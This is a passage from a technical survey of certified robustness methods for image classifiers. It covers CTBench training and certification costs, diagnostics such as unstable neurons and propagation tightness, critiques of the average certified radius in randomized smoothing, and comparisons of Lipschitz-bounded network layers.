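CTBench gives a formula for the amount of computation each method takes in training. T is the computation for an ordinary training step, M is the number of attack steps including restarts, and K is the number of classes. For TAPS and STAPS, t is the share of T used by the part of the network before the split.

| Method | Cost per batch |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | T |
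| Adversarial training | (M + 1)T |
| IBP | 2T |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T |
| SABR and MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) |
| STAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) + (M + 1)T |

The measured times, converted to hours, are:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255: training / certification | CIFAR-10, 8/255: training / certification | TinyImageNet: training / certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3.3 / 36 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 19 / 1.4 |
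| CROWN-IBP | 7.5 / 53 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 56 / 3.6 |
| SABR | 6.7 / 44 | 11 / 18 | 31 / 5.0 |
| TAPS | 31 / 31 | 9.2 / 11 | 78 / 4.2 |
| STAPS | 13 / 83 | 28 / 12 | 92 / 7.2 |
| MTL-IBP | 10 / 75 | 6.1 / 16 | 42 / 1.4 |

The formulas explain some of the differences. CROWN-IBP should take twice as long to train as IBP, and on these benchmarks it took between 1.9 and 3 times as long. TAPS is slower to train when the attack has to search through more of the network. It took about nine times as long as IBP at 2/255, where the attacked part contained five ReLU layers, and three times as long at 8/255, where it contained only one.

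The formula greatly overestimates SABR's training time. At 2/255, eight attack steps with three restarts give M = 24, so a batch should take 13 times as long as with IBP, but the measured training time was only twice as long. The formula counts passes through the network, but the actual time also depends on how efficiently the GPU runs them and on work that all methods share.

Training times help readers judge whether a gain in certified accuracy is worth the extra training time. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP took a little over twice as long to train as IBP, and its certified accuracy was 7.91 points higher. STAPS took five times as long as IBP for a gain of only 2.49 points. These times cover one final run per method and exclude tuning.

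CTBench used an older GPU model for MNIST and CIFAR-10 at 8/255 than for the other two benchmarks, so times from different columns aren't directly comparable. The number of undecided images gives a rough check on the certification times. For MTL-IBP on TinyImageNet, 76 images were left undecided, which would take about 21 hours if each ran to the 1,000-second limit, but CTBench lists only 1.4 hours. Either the verifier stopped early on most of these images or the listed time is incomplete.

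### Unstable neurons

Mao and colleagues also measured properties of the CTBench networks that might explain their certified accuracy. One is the share of unstable neurons, the ones that branch and bound splits. Counting them exactly is too hard, so CTBench runs 50 random perturbations of each image through the network and counts the neurons that switch. This gives a lower bound, and IBP gives an upper bound. The results for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 are:

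| Method | Certified accuracy | Unstable neurons, lower bound | Unstable neurons, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 55.99% | 0.97% | 1.26% |
| CROWN-IBP | 57.11% | 1.16% | 1.69% |
| TAPS | 61.27% | 1.00% | 1.68% |
| SABR | 63.61% | 1.37% | 2.82% |
| STAPS | 64.21% | 1.32% | 2.64% |
| MTL-IBP | 64.41% | 1.53% | 3.42% |

Unstable neurons make branch and bound harder, yet networks with more of them tend to have higher certified accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for both bounds. This is probably because a weaker IBP penalty lets a network fit the data better and also leaves more neurons unstable. The share of unstable neurons correlates even more strongly with the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy, at 0.94, although these estimates come from only six networks.

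The relationship doesn't extend to adversarial training. On MNIST at 0.1, an adversarially trained network had about three times as many unstable neurons as the IBP network, and the verifier certified almost nothing. Instability is therefore useful as a guide to how hard a network is to verify, but it isn't a score to maximise or minimise.

Random sampling can miss many unstable neurons because random changes to a neuron's inputs partly cancel. For a neuron with 27 inputs and weights of equal magnitude, the worst perturbation shifts its value about seven times as far as a typical sample does. IBP overcounts unstable neurons. For the MTL-IBP network, the upper bound from IBP on the share of unstable neurons is more than twice the lower bound from sampling, so the true share is quite uncertain.

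### Propagation tightness

Propagation tightness, which is 1 when IBP's bounds are exact, is usually infeasible to compute exactly for a ReLU network. The tightness study therefore estimates it by fixing each ReLU in its state on the unperturbed image, which makes the network linear, so the formulas for linear networks apply. On a small MNIST network trained with a radius of 0.05, the estimate was within 0.5% of the exact value up to the training radius and within 2.2% at twice that radius.

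The same study compared five training methods on a four-layer CIFAR-10 network. The certified accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier papers:

| Method | 2/255: tightness | 2/255: certified accuracy | 8/255: tightness | 8/255: certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.001 | – | 0.007 | – |
| COLT | 0.009 | 60.7% | 0.057 | 26.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 62.0% | 0.124 | 27.9% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 57.7% | 0.950 | 31.2% |
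| IBP | 0.803 | 51.3% | 0.977 | 31.0% |

Looser certified networks do better at 2/255, and tighter ones do better at 8/255. CTBench's six methods show a similar split. Their certified accuracy rises consistently as tightness falls on MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but there is no clear relationship on MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Tightness tracks certified accuracy more closely than the other diagnostics in CTBench, but only at the small radii.

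Even there, lowering tightness eventually stops helping, since networks trained with PGD are the loosest and get almost no certificates. Tightness also does not measure the size of the margin. The earlier example with margin 0.5 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) has a tightness of zero at any positive x, even though the network is robust.

### Active neurons

Model utilization is the share of neurons that are active on an unperturbed image. After ordinary training, it is about 43% on MNIST and 36% on CIFAR-10. IBP training tends to switch neurons off, so one might expect better methods to keep more of them active.

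CTBench found no such pattern. On MNIST at 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than IBP but higher natural and certified accuracy. At 0.3 they had more active neurons than IBP, but their certified accuracy was only 0.15 and 0.10 points higher. On CIFAR-10, no certified method kept more neurons active at the larger radius. Utilization therefore doesn't reliably track certified accuracy at any radius. It also doesn't distinguish a neuron that is always off from one that responds only to certain images, even though the latter may be useful for classification.

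### Accuracy on corrupted images

MNIST-C and CIFAR-10-C are versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 with changes such as blur, noise and altered brightness. CTBench divides a network's accuracy on these images by its natural accuracy. The ratio measures the fraction of its accuracy that a network keeps under changes that were not part of its training.

Compared with ordinary training, certified training generally helped with blur, noise and pixelation but not with changes in brightness or contrast. It did better than adversarial training on MNIST images reduced to their edges, and worse on images with an added stripe. The training radius usually made little difference, and the methods' ranking by certified accuracy didn't predict their ranking on corrupted images. Mao and colleagues suggest that certified training mainly protects the immediate neighbourhood of an image, while a change in brightness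 moves the image out of it. This can't be the full explanation, because strong noise also exceeds the certified radius.

Dividing accuracy on corrupted images by natural accuracy favors networks with low natural accuracy. The MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 54.28% natural accuracy, compared with 91.27% after ordinary training. If it lost no accuracy on corrupted images, its ratio would be 100%, but an ordinarily trained network with a ratio of 60% would be about as accurate on those images. Papers should report the accuracy on corrupted images alongside the ratio.

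### Images that no method certifies

CTBench also counts how many of its six certified networks succeed on each test image, and compares the counts with what independent failures would produce:

| Benchmark | Certified by none | Expected | Certified by all six | Expected | Certified by at least one | Best single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 | 99.07% | 98.52% |
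| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 | 95.48% | 93.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 | 76.50% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 | 47.94% | 35.41% |

On MNIST at 0.3, each of the six networks fails to certify about 6.2% of the images. If the failures were independent, all six would fail on 0.062⁶ × 10,000 images, or about 0.0006. They all fail on 452, nearly three quarters of each network's failures. A shared architecture doesn't explain the overlap, because the smaller CNN5 and the standard CNN7, both trained with IBP, fail on 526 of the same images, compared with 48 expected if their failures were independent.

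Mao and colleagues conclude that some images may be intrinsically difficult, and suggest training on easier images first. But independence is a weak baseline, because every dataset contains easier and harder images. The six methods also share the same training data and all use IBP, so an image that none of them certifies may still be certifiable with a different approach. Checking which extra images SortNet certifies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would be a good test of this.

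The counts also show roughly how much room for improvement remains. On MNIST at 0.3, a network that certified every image that any of the six can certify would gain only 1.53 points over the best of them. Any larger gain would require certifying images that none of the six methods currently can. On CIFAR-10, the same calculation gives about 12 points at either radius. One network may not be able to certify all these images at once, but a CNN7 can certify each one individually.

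The full counts also help with the statistical comparison in the previous section, which depends on how many images two networks disagree about. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a pair of the six networks disagrees on about 1,500 images on average. For a typical pair, two standard errors is therefore about 78 images, or 0.78 points, and a lead must be larger than that to pass the threshold. On MNIST at 0.3, the average is about 160 images and the threshold about 0.25 points.

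### What a certificate tells a user

In *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that major problems remain before certified robustness is useful in real applications. They criticise the lack of clear criteria for judging certification methods and describe a "paradox of detection without distinction", in which a certificate proves that a prediction is stable but doesn't show whether it is correct or whether someone has already altered the input.

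Certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify because they have the labels. A user doesn't have the labels, so can't tell whether a certified prediction is correct. CTBench's MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 misclassifies 21.18% of the unperturbed test images, and the verifier might prove some of these wrong predictions stable. If it proved all of them stable, only 75% of the certified predictions would be correct. Researchers could measure the actual percentage by also running the verifier on the misclassified images, using the predicted class in place of the label.

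A missing certificate is ambiguous too. The same network classifies 14.41% of the unperturbed images correctly but without a certificate, so a user who treated every missing certificate as a sign of an attack would raise many false alarms. An attacker can also remove a certificate. An altered image may lie ε from the original, so a ball of radius ε around it can reach 2ε from the original, beyond the region covered by the original's certificate at ε. To know how many images would keep their certificates under attack, a user needs the certified accuracy at 2ε, which a radius curve would show.

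If the verifier certifies an altered image at ε and the attacker changed the original by no more than ε, the original lies inside the certified ball and must have the same prediction. Researchers have used larger changes to make smoothed classifiers issue certificates for wrong predictions.

Cullen and colleagues seem to have received no direct published reply, but *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) had already defended this kind of certification. It calls robustness to small perturbations a minimal requirement for security-critical uses, which is compatible with the view that certification alone doesn't make a system secure. It also argues that certification ends the contest between new defences and new attacks. This is true within the stated radius, where no future attack can invalidate a sound proof.

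Two of its other arguments have weaker support in CTBench. It argues that local robustness should bring benefits beyond security, but the results on corrupted images are mixed. It also suggests that accuracy, robustness and certifiability may not fundamentally conflict. On MNIST at 0.1, MTL-IBP's natural accuracy is within 0.32 points of ordinary training's, but on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it is 12.45 points lower. The larger gap could reflect a fundamental conflict or a weakness of current methods.

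## Average certified radius and comparisons with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing runs a network on many noisy copies of an input and calculates a certified radius from how often the predictions agree. This works for networks of any size, but its results are hard to compare with those of deterministic methods, which bound neuron activations instead of sampling. Many papers rank smoothing methods by their average certified radius, which can hide poor accuracy on difficult inputs.

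### How smoothing certifies a prediction

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier predicts the class that the base classifier returns most often under this noise. If p_A is the probability of that class, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

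R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

can change the smoothed prediction. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2.

The proof uses the base classifier that a perturbation of length δ would harm most. With two classes, this classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. After the perturbation, it still returns the original class with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − δ/σ), which exceeds one half as long as δ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Such a classifier is always possible, so p_A alone can't justify a larger radius.

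Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the certificate relies on sampling:

1. Classify a small batch of noisy copies and take the most common answer as the prediction.
2. Classify N new copies and count how many get the same answer.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that is correct with probability at least 1 − α.
4. If the bound exceeds 0.5, use it in the formula for R. Otherwise, abstain.

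The usual values are N = 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001. Even if all the copies get the same answer, the lower bound on that answer's probability is α^(1/N), or 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.81σ. With 10,000 copies, the limit is 3.20σ.

More noise allows larger certified radii but makes images harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues report 67% natural accuracy at σ = 0.25 and 44% at σ = 1. They also list a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2 with σ = 0.5, which is probably a misprint, because the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is 1.9.

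### Average certified radius

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over the test set, with misclassified inputs counted as zero. Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured it on CIFAR-10 along with the accuracy for each class:

| σ | ACR | Average radius, correct predictions only | Lowest class accuracy | Highest class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
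| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 55.4% | 89.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

Without the zeros assigned to misclassified inputs, the average certified radius (ACR) would keep rising while the classifier became nearly useless. But ACR can also hide large differences. It is almost the same at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1, although accuracy on the worst class falls by half.

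In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop using ACR. They reviewed 13 smoothing papers from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten modified the model and claimed a new state of the art, and seven of these based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

### A classifier that ignores its input

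Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for every CIFAR-10 image. All noisy copies get the same answer, so with 100,000 copies each prediction has a certified radius of 3.81σ. The ten classes are equally common, so a tenth of the predictions are correct and

ACR = 0.1 × 3.81σ = 0.381σ

This grows without limit as σ increases. Above σ = 2.2, it exceeds 0.844, the highest ACR that Sun and colleagues report for CIFAR-10.

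The paper's theorem keeps σ fixed and raises the number of samples instead. ACR then also grows without limit, but so slowly that doubling it from the usual setting would take more than 500 trillion samples per image. Papers normally compare methods at the same σ, where the constant classifier has a lower ACR than a trained network. At σ = 1, it scores 0.38, while a network trained on noisy images reaches 0.534. The constant classifier is a good reason not to compare ACR across noise levels, but an objection to rankings at a fixed σ needs a separate argument.

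### Why easy inputs dominate

That argument comes from the shape of Φ⁻¹, which becomes very steep near 1. Here p_A is the share of noisy copies that the base classifier gets right:

| p_A | Certified radius | Slope of the radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.5σ |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 5.7σ |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 38σ |
| 0.999 | 3.09σ | 297σ |

Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 corrects fewer than one noisy copy in a hundred, but it adds 0.76σ to the certified radius. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.76 on another image turns a wrong prediction into a correct one and adds only 0.71σ, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.49 adds nothing because p_A stays below 0.5.

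The number of samples affects the ranking too. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class problem at σ = 1. One always gives the same answer, and the other has p_A = 0.9 on every input:

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 1.26 |

The last row follows from the same formulas. At that sample size, the second classifier classifies every input correctly and certifies each one at radius 1. The constant classifier is correct on only half of them, but its ACR is about 50% higher.

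### A leading ACR without the hard images

Sun and colleagues then tested whether they could match the best methods by concentrating on easy images. They started from ordinary training on noisy images and made three changes:

- After 60 or 70 of the 150 epochs, they discarded training images with p_A below 0.4 or 0.5. This left 91% of the images at σ = 0.25, 80% at 0.5 and 58% at 1.
- They trained more often on images with a large certified radius.
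- They replaced random noise with noise of the same length that an attack had adjusted to cause errors.

The table compares the results on CIFAR-10 with noise training alone and with CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR:

| σ | Training | ACR | Natural accuracy | Certified at L2 radius 0.5 | Certified at L2 radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Noise only | 0.486 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 0% |
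| | CAT-RS | 0.562 | 76.3% | 58.8% | 0% |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.564 | 76.6% | 59.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% |
| | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% |
| 1 | Noise only | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 13.1% |
| | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 24.9% |
| | Sun and colleagues | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 25.6% |

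The new method clearly leads only at σ = 1. At σ = 0.25, its average certified radius over three seeds is 0.561, slightly below that of CAT-RS. On ImageNet, it achieves 85% to 97% of the best earlier method's gain over noise training. Matching those methods is enough to support the argument, because the new method's training deliberately ignores many hard images.

Neglect of hard images explains only part of the lost natural accuracy. At σ = 0.25, discarding them without the other two changes left natural accuracy at 81.2% and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 50.0% to 53.7%. The adjusted noise alone reduced natural accuracy to 76.7%. At σ = 1, however, discarding hard images reduced natural accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%.

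A higher ACR can also reflect useful progress. At σ = 0.5, CAT-RS certifies almost three times as many images at radius 1.5 as noise training does. Sun and colleagues acknowledge such gains at large radii, but ACR doesn't show the accompanying 6.4-point loss in natural accuracy.

### Reporting the distribution of p_A

When papers use the same N and α, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across all values of σ. This suits users who know what radius they need, but the resulting curve may combine several classifiers.

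For other cases, they propose publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with about 100,000 noisy copies per image. Readers can then calculate certified accuracy for a different sample size without running the network. Suppose a user can run only 100 copies per image and accepts α = 0.01. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 0.5 then requires a p_A of at least 0.81. In Sun and colleagues' network, 31.6% of test images meet this requirement. That share is the expected certified accuracy, compared with 36.5% in the original test.

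*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) derives the average loss from using fewer samples, but points out that the loss at a particular radius depends on the model and dataset, so a general correction can't replace the distribution.

Under the new proposal, one classifier is better than another only if it has a larger share of images above every p_A threshold from 0.5 to 1. Often neither classifier meets this condition. Sun and colleagues report results for seven training methods at σ = 0.5, and only one of the 21 pairs of methods has the same order at every reported radius.

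### Later use of both kinds of measure

*Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) still uses ACR but divides it by σ. This stops a constant classifier's score from growing with the noise, but easy inputs dominate the average as before.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report certified accuracy by radius instead. Their method uses one smoothed network to choose σ for each image and another to classify it, and certifies the smaller of the two radii. The baseline is denoised smoothing, in which a diffusion model removes noise before an ordinary classifier makes its prediction. On CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies, the results include:

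| L2 radius | Denoised smoothing, σ = 0.5 | Dual smoothing, σ from 0.25 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.49% | 70.53% |
| 0.5 | 49.46% | 45.27% |
| 1.25 | 19.54% | 17.84% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 8.83% |

The paper describes dual smoothing as strong at both small and large radii, but the fixed noise level does better at the first three radii, even without the fine-tuning that the dual classifier received. The baseline scores zero at a radius of 1.75 because the sample is too small. With 10,000 noisy copies, σ = 0.5 can't certify any radius above 1.6, whereas 100,000 would raise the limit to 1.9. An average over all radii would have hidden both facts.

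### Smoothing against deterministic training

For the L-infinity norm, Mao and colleagues compare their CTBench networks with published results for adaptive randomized smoothing. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) designed this method in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* to reduce the penalty for converting an L2 certificate to L-infinity. A first network produces a mask from a noisy image to fade out irrelevant pixels. Masking leaves less of the image for an L-infinity attacker to influence, so the second step can add less noise for the same guarantee.

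On CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracy of adaptive smoothing is well below that of the best CTBench networks at both radii. Mao and colleagues conclude that deterministic methods lead for this norm.

The direction of this result is probably right, but the gap is too large because other smoothed classifiers do better. An L2 certificate of radius 0.5 covers the L-infinity ball at 2/255 on CIFAR-10, and one of radius 1.75 covers the ball at 8/255. The L2 results in the two smoothing papers from 2025 therefore imply these minimum certified accuracies:

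| Classifier | 2/255: natural / certified | 8/255: natural / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | 65.47% / 51.98% | 39.86% / 14.57% |
| Smoothing with the easy-image training | 76.6% / at least 59.3% | 59.3% / at least 23.0% |
| Denoised smoothing | 86.61% / at least 57.02% | 47.98% / at least 7.32% |
| IBP | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |

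MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy shrinks from 12.4 points to about 5 at 2/255, and from 20.8 to about 12 at 8/255. Denoised smoothing has 7.8 points more natural accuracy than MTL-IBP at 2/255, so neither method is better on both measures.

Several differences still make the comparison uneven:

- **Norm.** Gaussian smoothing naturally certifies L2 balls, while the CTBench networks trained for L-infinity. A test at L2 radius 0.5 would favour smoothing, because L-infinity certificates guarantee only tiny L2 radii.
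- **Type of certificate.** A deterministic proof always holds if the verifier is sound. With α = 0.001, each smoothing certificate may be false with a probability of up to 0.1%, or at most ten expected errors in 10,000 images. This is too few to affect the ranking, but it may matter to a user.
- **Cost.** Certifying one image with denoised smoothing and 10,000 copies took 14 seconds on a consumer GPU. The verifier αβ-CROWN averaged 47 seconds for the MTL-IBP networks in the 2026 search, so smoothing isn't necessarily slower to certify. But CNN7 needs only one pass for an ordinary prediction, while a smoothed classifier typically needs about 100. *RRISE* (2026) still describes sampling as an obstacle for applications that need fast answers.
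- **Networks.** Denoised smoothing uses a pretrained classifier with 87 million parameters and a denoiser with 50 million. CNN7 has about 17 million and has to be simple enough for a verifier.

### No common protocol for smoothing

No benchmark from 2025 or 2026 seems to have retuned smoothing methods under one protocol. Mao and colleagues suspect that comparisons between smoothing methods are unfair, as they are between deterministic methods, because papers use different networks, training procedures and noise. Mao and colleagues leave a unified benchmark to future work.

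The closest substitute is Sun and colleagues' comparison of seven training methods with the same architecture, noise levels and sample size. But they tuned only their own method and took the networks or settings for the earlier ones from the original papers. Even the ACR of their noise-training baseline varies at σ = 0.5, from 0.562 in the main comparison to 0.525 in the test of individual changes. This difference of 0.037 is larger than the 0.022 that separates the three best methods.

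A common protocol would also have to fix the certification formula. Cohen and colleagues' general version uses the probability p_B of the second most likely class:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If p_A is 0.45 and p_B is 0.15, the general formula gives a radius of 0.46σ, while the simpler formula certifies nothing because p_A is below one half. The general formula needs reliable bounds for several classes at once, which means dividing the permitted error α among them. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, report that some earlier work divided it incorrectly, so its certificates may fail more often than stated. Their method groups unlikely classes together, which leaves fewer bounds to calculate and a larger share of α for each.

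## Comparing networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

When a network's outputs can change only at a limited rate, the logits of a single prediction give a certified radius, without the repeated sampling of randomized smoothing or a verifier that searches for proofs. A verifier's time limit therefore doesn't affect comparisons of these networks, but model size, the loss function and the training data do, and these usually differ from paper to paper.

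### A certificate from a single prediction

A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if moving the input by a distance δ never moves its vector of logits by more than Lδ. Suppose the correct class leads the runner-up by a margin M. The shortest L2 change that closes this gap lowers the first logit by M/2 and raises the second by M/2. Its length is √((M/2)² + (M/2)²) = M/√2, so the prediction can't change until the input has moved by at least

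R = M / (√2 L)

The certified L2 radius is the margin divided by √2·L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If L is 1, certifying a radius of 36/255 takes a margin of 0.20, and a radius of 1 takes a margin of 1.41.

A large margin does not guarantee robustness if the Lipschitz constant L is unknown. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has a margin of only 0.34, which is enough to certify a radius of 0.24.

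One pass over the test set gives the natural accuracy and the certified accuracy at every radius, which can be much faster than randomized smoothing. In image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that smoothing took about 600 times as long per prediction to match a Lipschitz-constrained network.

The certificates can still be loose because computing L exactly is NP-hard, so most methods multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. A linear layer's constant is the most it can stretch any vector. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The product is 2 × 2 = 4, which shrinks every certified radius to a quarter. Orthogonal layers avoid this loss because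 they preserve the length of every vector. Most designs therefore keep their weight matrices orthogonal or nearly so, and *LiST* (2026) notes that certified defences have traditionally fixed L at 1.

The Lipschitz constants used in a comparison can be wrong. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, point out that earlier work used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation function, although the exact value is 1/4. In a network with one sigmoid layer, correcting this would quadruple every certified radius while leaving the weights unchanged.

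An underestimate is worse, because it produces false certificates. Some programs estimate a layer's constant with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If the estimate were 5% too low in each of ten layers, the product would be 40% too low and the certified radii 67% too large. Brau and colleagues also cite flaws in the code of GloRo, an earlier method. In one demonstration, that code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an L2 radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

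### How the loss favours some radii over others

Training has to produce large margins as well as good predictions. A common loss has two settings for this, an offset m and a temperature t. With two classes, it is

loss = t × ln(1 + exp((m − M)/t))

The slope of this loss shows how strongly training pushes the margin M upwards:

push = 1 / (1 + exp((M − m)/t))

An image with a margin of 0.6 has just enough for a certificate at 108/255. With m = 0.2, the loss's push to enlarge that margin is 0.02 at temperature t = 0.1 but 0.40 at t = 1. A high temperature therefore keeps training focused on enlarging margins that are already large, which raises certified accuracy at large radii and lowers natural accuracy. Dividing the logits by t also divides their Lipschitz constant by t, so tuning the temperature amounts to tuning the Lipschitz constant of the logits passed to the loss.

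Two published CIFAR-10 networks, built from layers called CPL and AOL, illustrate how much the test radius can matter. Hu and colleagues list them with these results:

| Layer | Parameters | Natural accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPL | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |

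The AOL and CPL networks score almost the same at 36/255, but AOL leads by 16 points at 108/255. The layer may not be the main reason for this gap, because the paper that introduced AOL also added the temperature to the loss, while *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2021), which introduced CPL, used plain cross-entropy. BRONet (2025) uses a loss with the opposite effect to a high temperature, since it does less to increase margins that already exceed the target.

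The CPL paper also shows how uneven baselines can be. Its researchers retrained one rival, SOC, under their own settings and reproduced the best published model of another, Cayley. For an improved version of SOC, they copied the published numbers because its code wasn't public. They did treat one of SOC's improvements, normalising the last layer, fairly. It helped every method on CIFAR-100, so they used it in all their networks there. If only the SOC networks had used it, the gain would have looked like an advantage of SOC's layers.

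### The same layers in similar networks

Hu and colleagues quote results for several layers from two kinds of source. The first column below contains results published for separate networks without generated training images. The second comes from Lai and colleagues (2025), who compared the layers in networks of similar size and added generated images in every case. Each cell gives the number of parameters, then natural accuracy and certified accuracy at 36/255 and 108/255 on CIFAR-10:

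| Layer or method | Separate results | Comparison by Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 million: 74.6% / 61.4% / 32.1% | 68 million: 86.7% / 77.7% / 54.3% |
| SOC | 27 million: 76.3% / 62.6% / 36.0% | 83 million: 86.6% / 78.2% / 54.1% |
| LOT | 18 million: 77.1% / 64.3% / 36.3% | 59 million: 85.7% / 76.4% / 52.2% |
| SLL | 236 million: 73.3% / 64.8% / 47.1% | 83 million: 85.6% / 76.8% / 53.3% |
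| LiResNet | 83 million: 81.0% / 69.8% / 42.9% | 83 million: 86.7% / 78.1% / 54.2% |
| BRO | 68 million: 81.6% / 70.6% / 42.5% | 68 million: 87.2% / 78.3% / 54.5% |

At 36/255, the separate results span 9.2 points, but the results from the common comparison span only 1.9. LOT goes from 2.9 points ahead of Cayley to 1.3 points behind it. At 108/255, SLL's lead over LOT shrinks from 10.8 points to 1.1. Most of the apparent differences between these layers therefore came from the networks and training around them.

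BRO ranks first in the common comparison, but its lead over SOC at 36/255 is only 10 test images out of 10,000. Lai and colleagues also invented BRO, so they may have tuned it more carefully than the other methods.

BRO and LiResNet each have the same number of parameters in both columns, so their rows show roughly how much generated images add. BRO gains 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255, and LiResNet gains similar amounts. Brau and colleagues cite a study in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. A paper that uses generated images for its own method but not for its baselines could therefore report a large gain even if its layer is unremarkable.

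Parameter counts are a weaker guide. The CPL network has 13 times as many parameters as the LOT network in the first column, but their certified accuracies at 36/255 differ by only 0.1 points.

### Equal training time and ranks over many datasets

Layers also differ in how much computation they need. SOC approximates its orthogonal convolution with a series that the network must evaluate for every input, even after training. Most other layers let the user compute the final weights once and store them. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues measured 5.3 minutes per epoch for a LiResNet and 10.5 for a BRONet, so the LiResNet could train for almost twice as many epochs in the same time.

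Prach, Brau and colleagues took this into account in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) by giving the layers equal training time. A network with faster layers can then be larger or train for more epochs. They also compared memory use and speed, in addition to certified accuracy. According to the 2026 tutorial, which Brau also co-wrote, the comparison showed that a residual term improves performance. Layers with such a term, like CPL and SLL, add their input to the result of their computation. SLL has no such advantage in the results from Lai and colleagues, perhaps because those networks were trained on far more images.

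Brau and colleagues deliberately don't rank the layers in their tutorial, arguing that the best choice depends on the available memory and compute, the architecture and the target radius. This is reasonable, but it means the most recent overview of the field contains no new common evaluation.

Juston and colleagues took a different approach in their study of 121 datasets. They ranked the methods on each dataset and averaged the ranks, which avoids averaging accuracies from tests of very different difficulty. Two methods differ significantly in the Nemenyi test, the one they used, if their average ranks differ by more than

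q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N))

where k is the number of methods, N the number of datasets and q a constant that depends on k. For six methods and 121 datasets, the threshold at the 5% level is 0.685, the value in the study.

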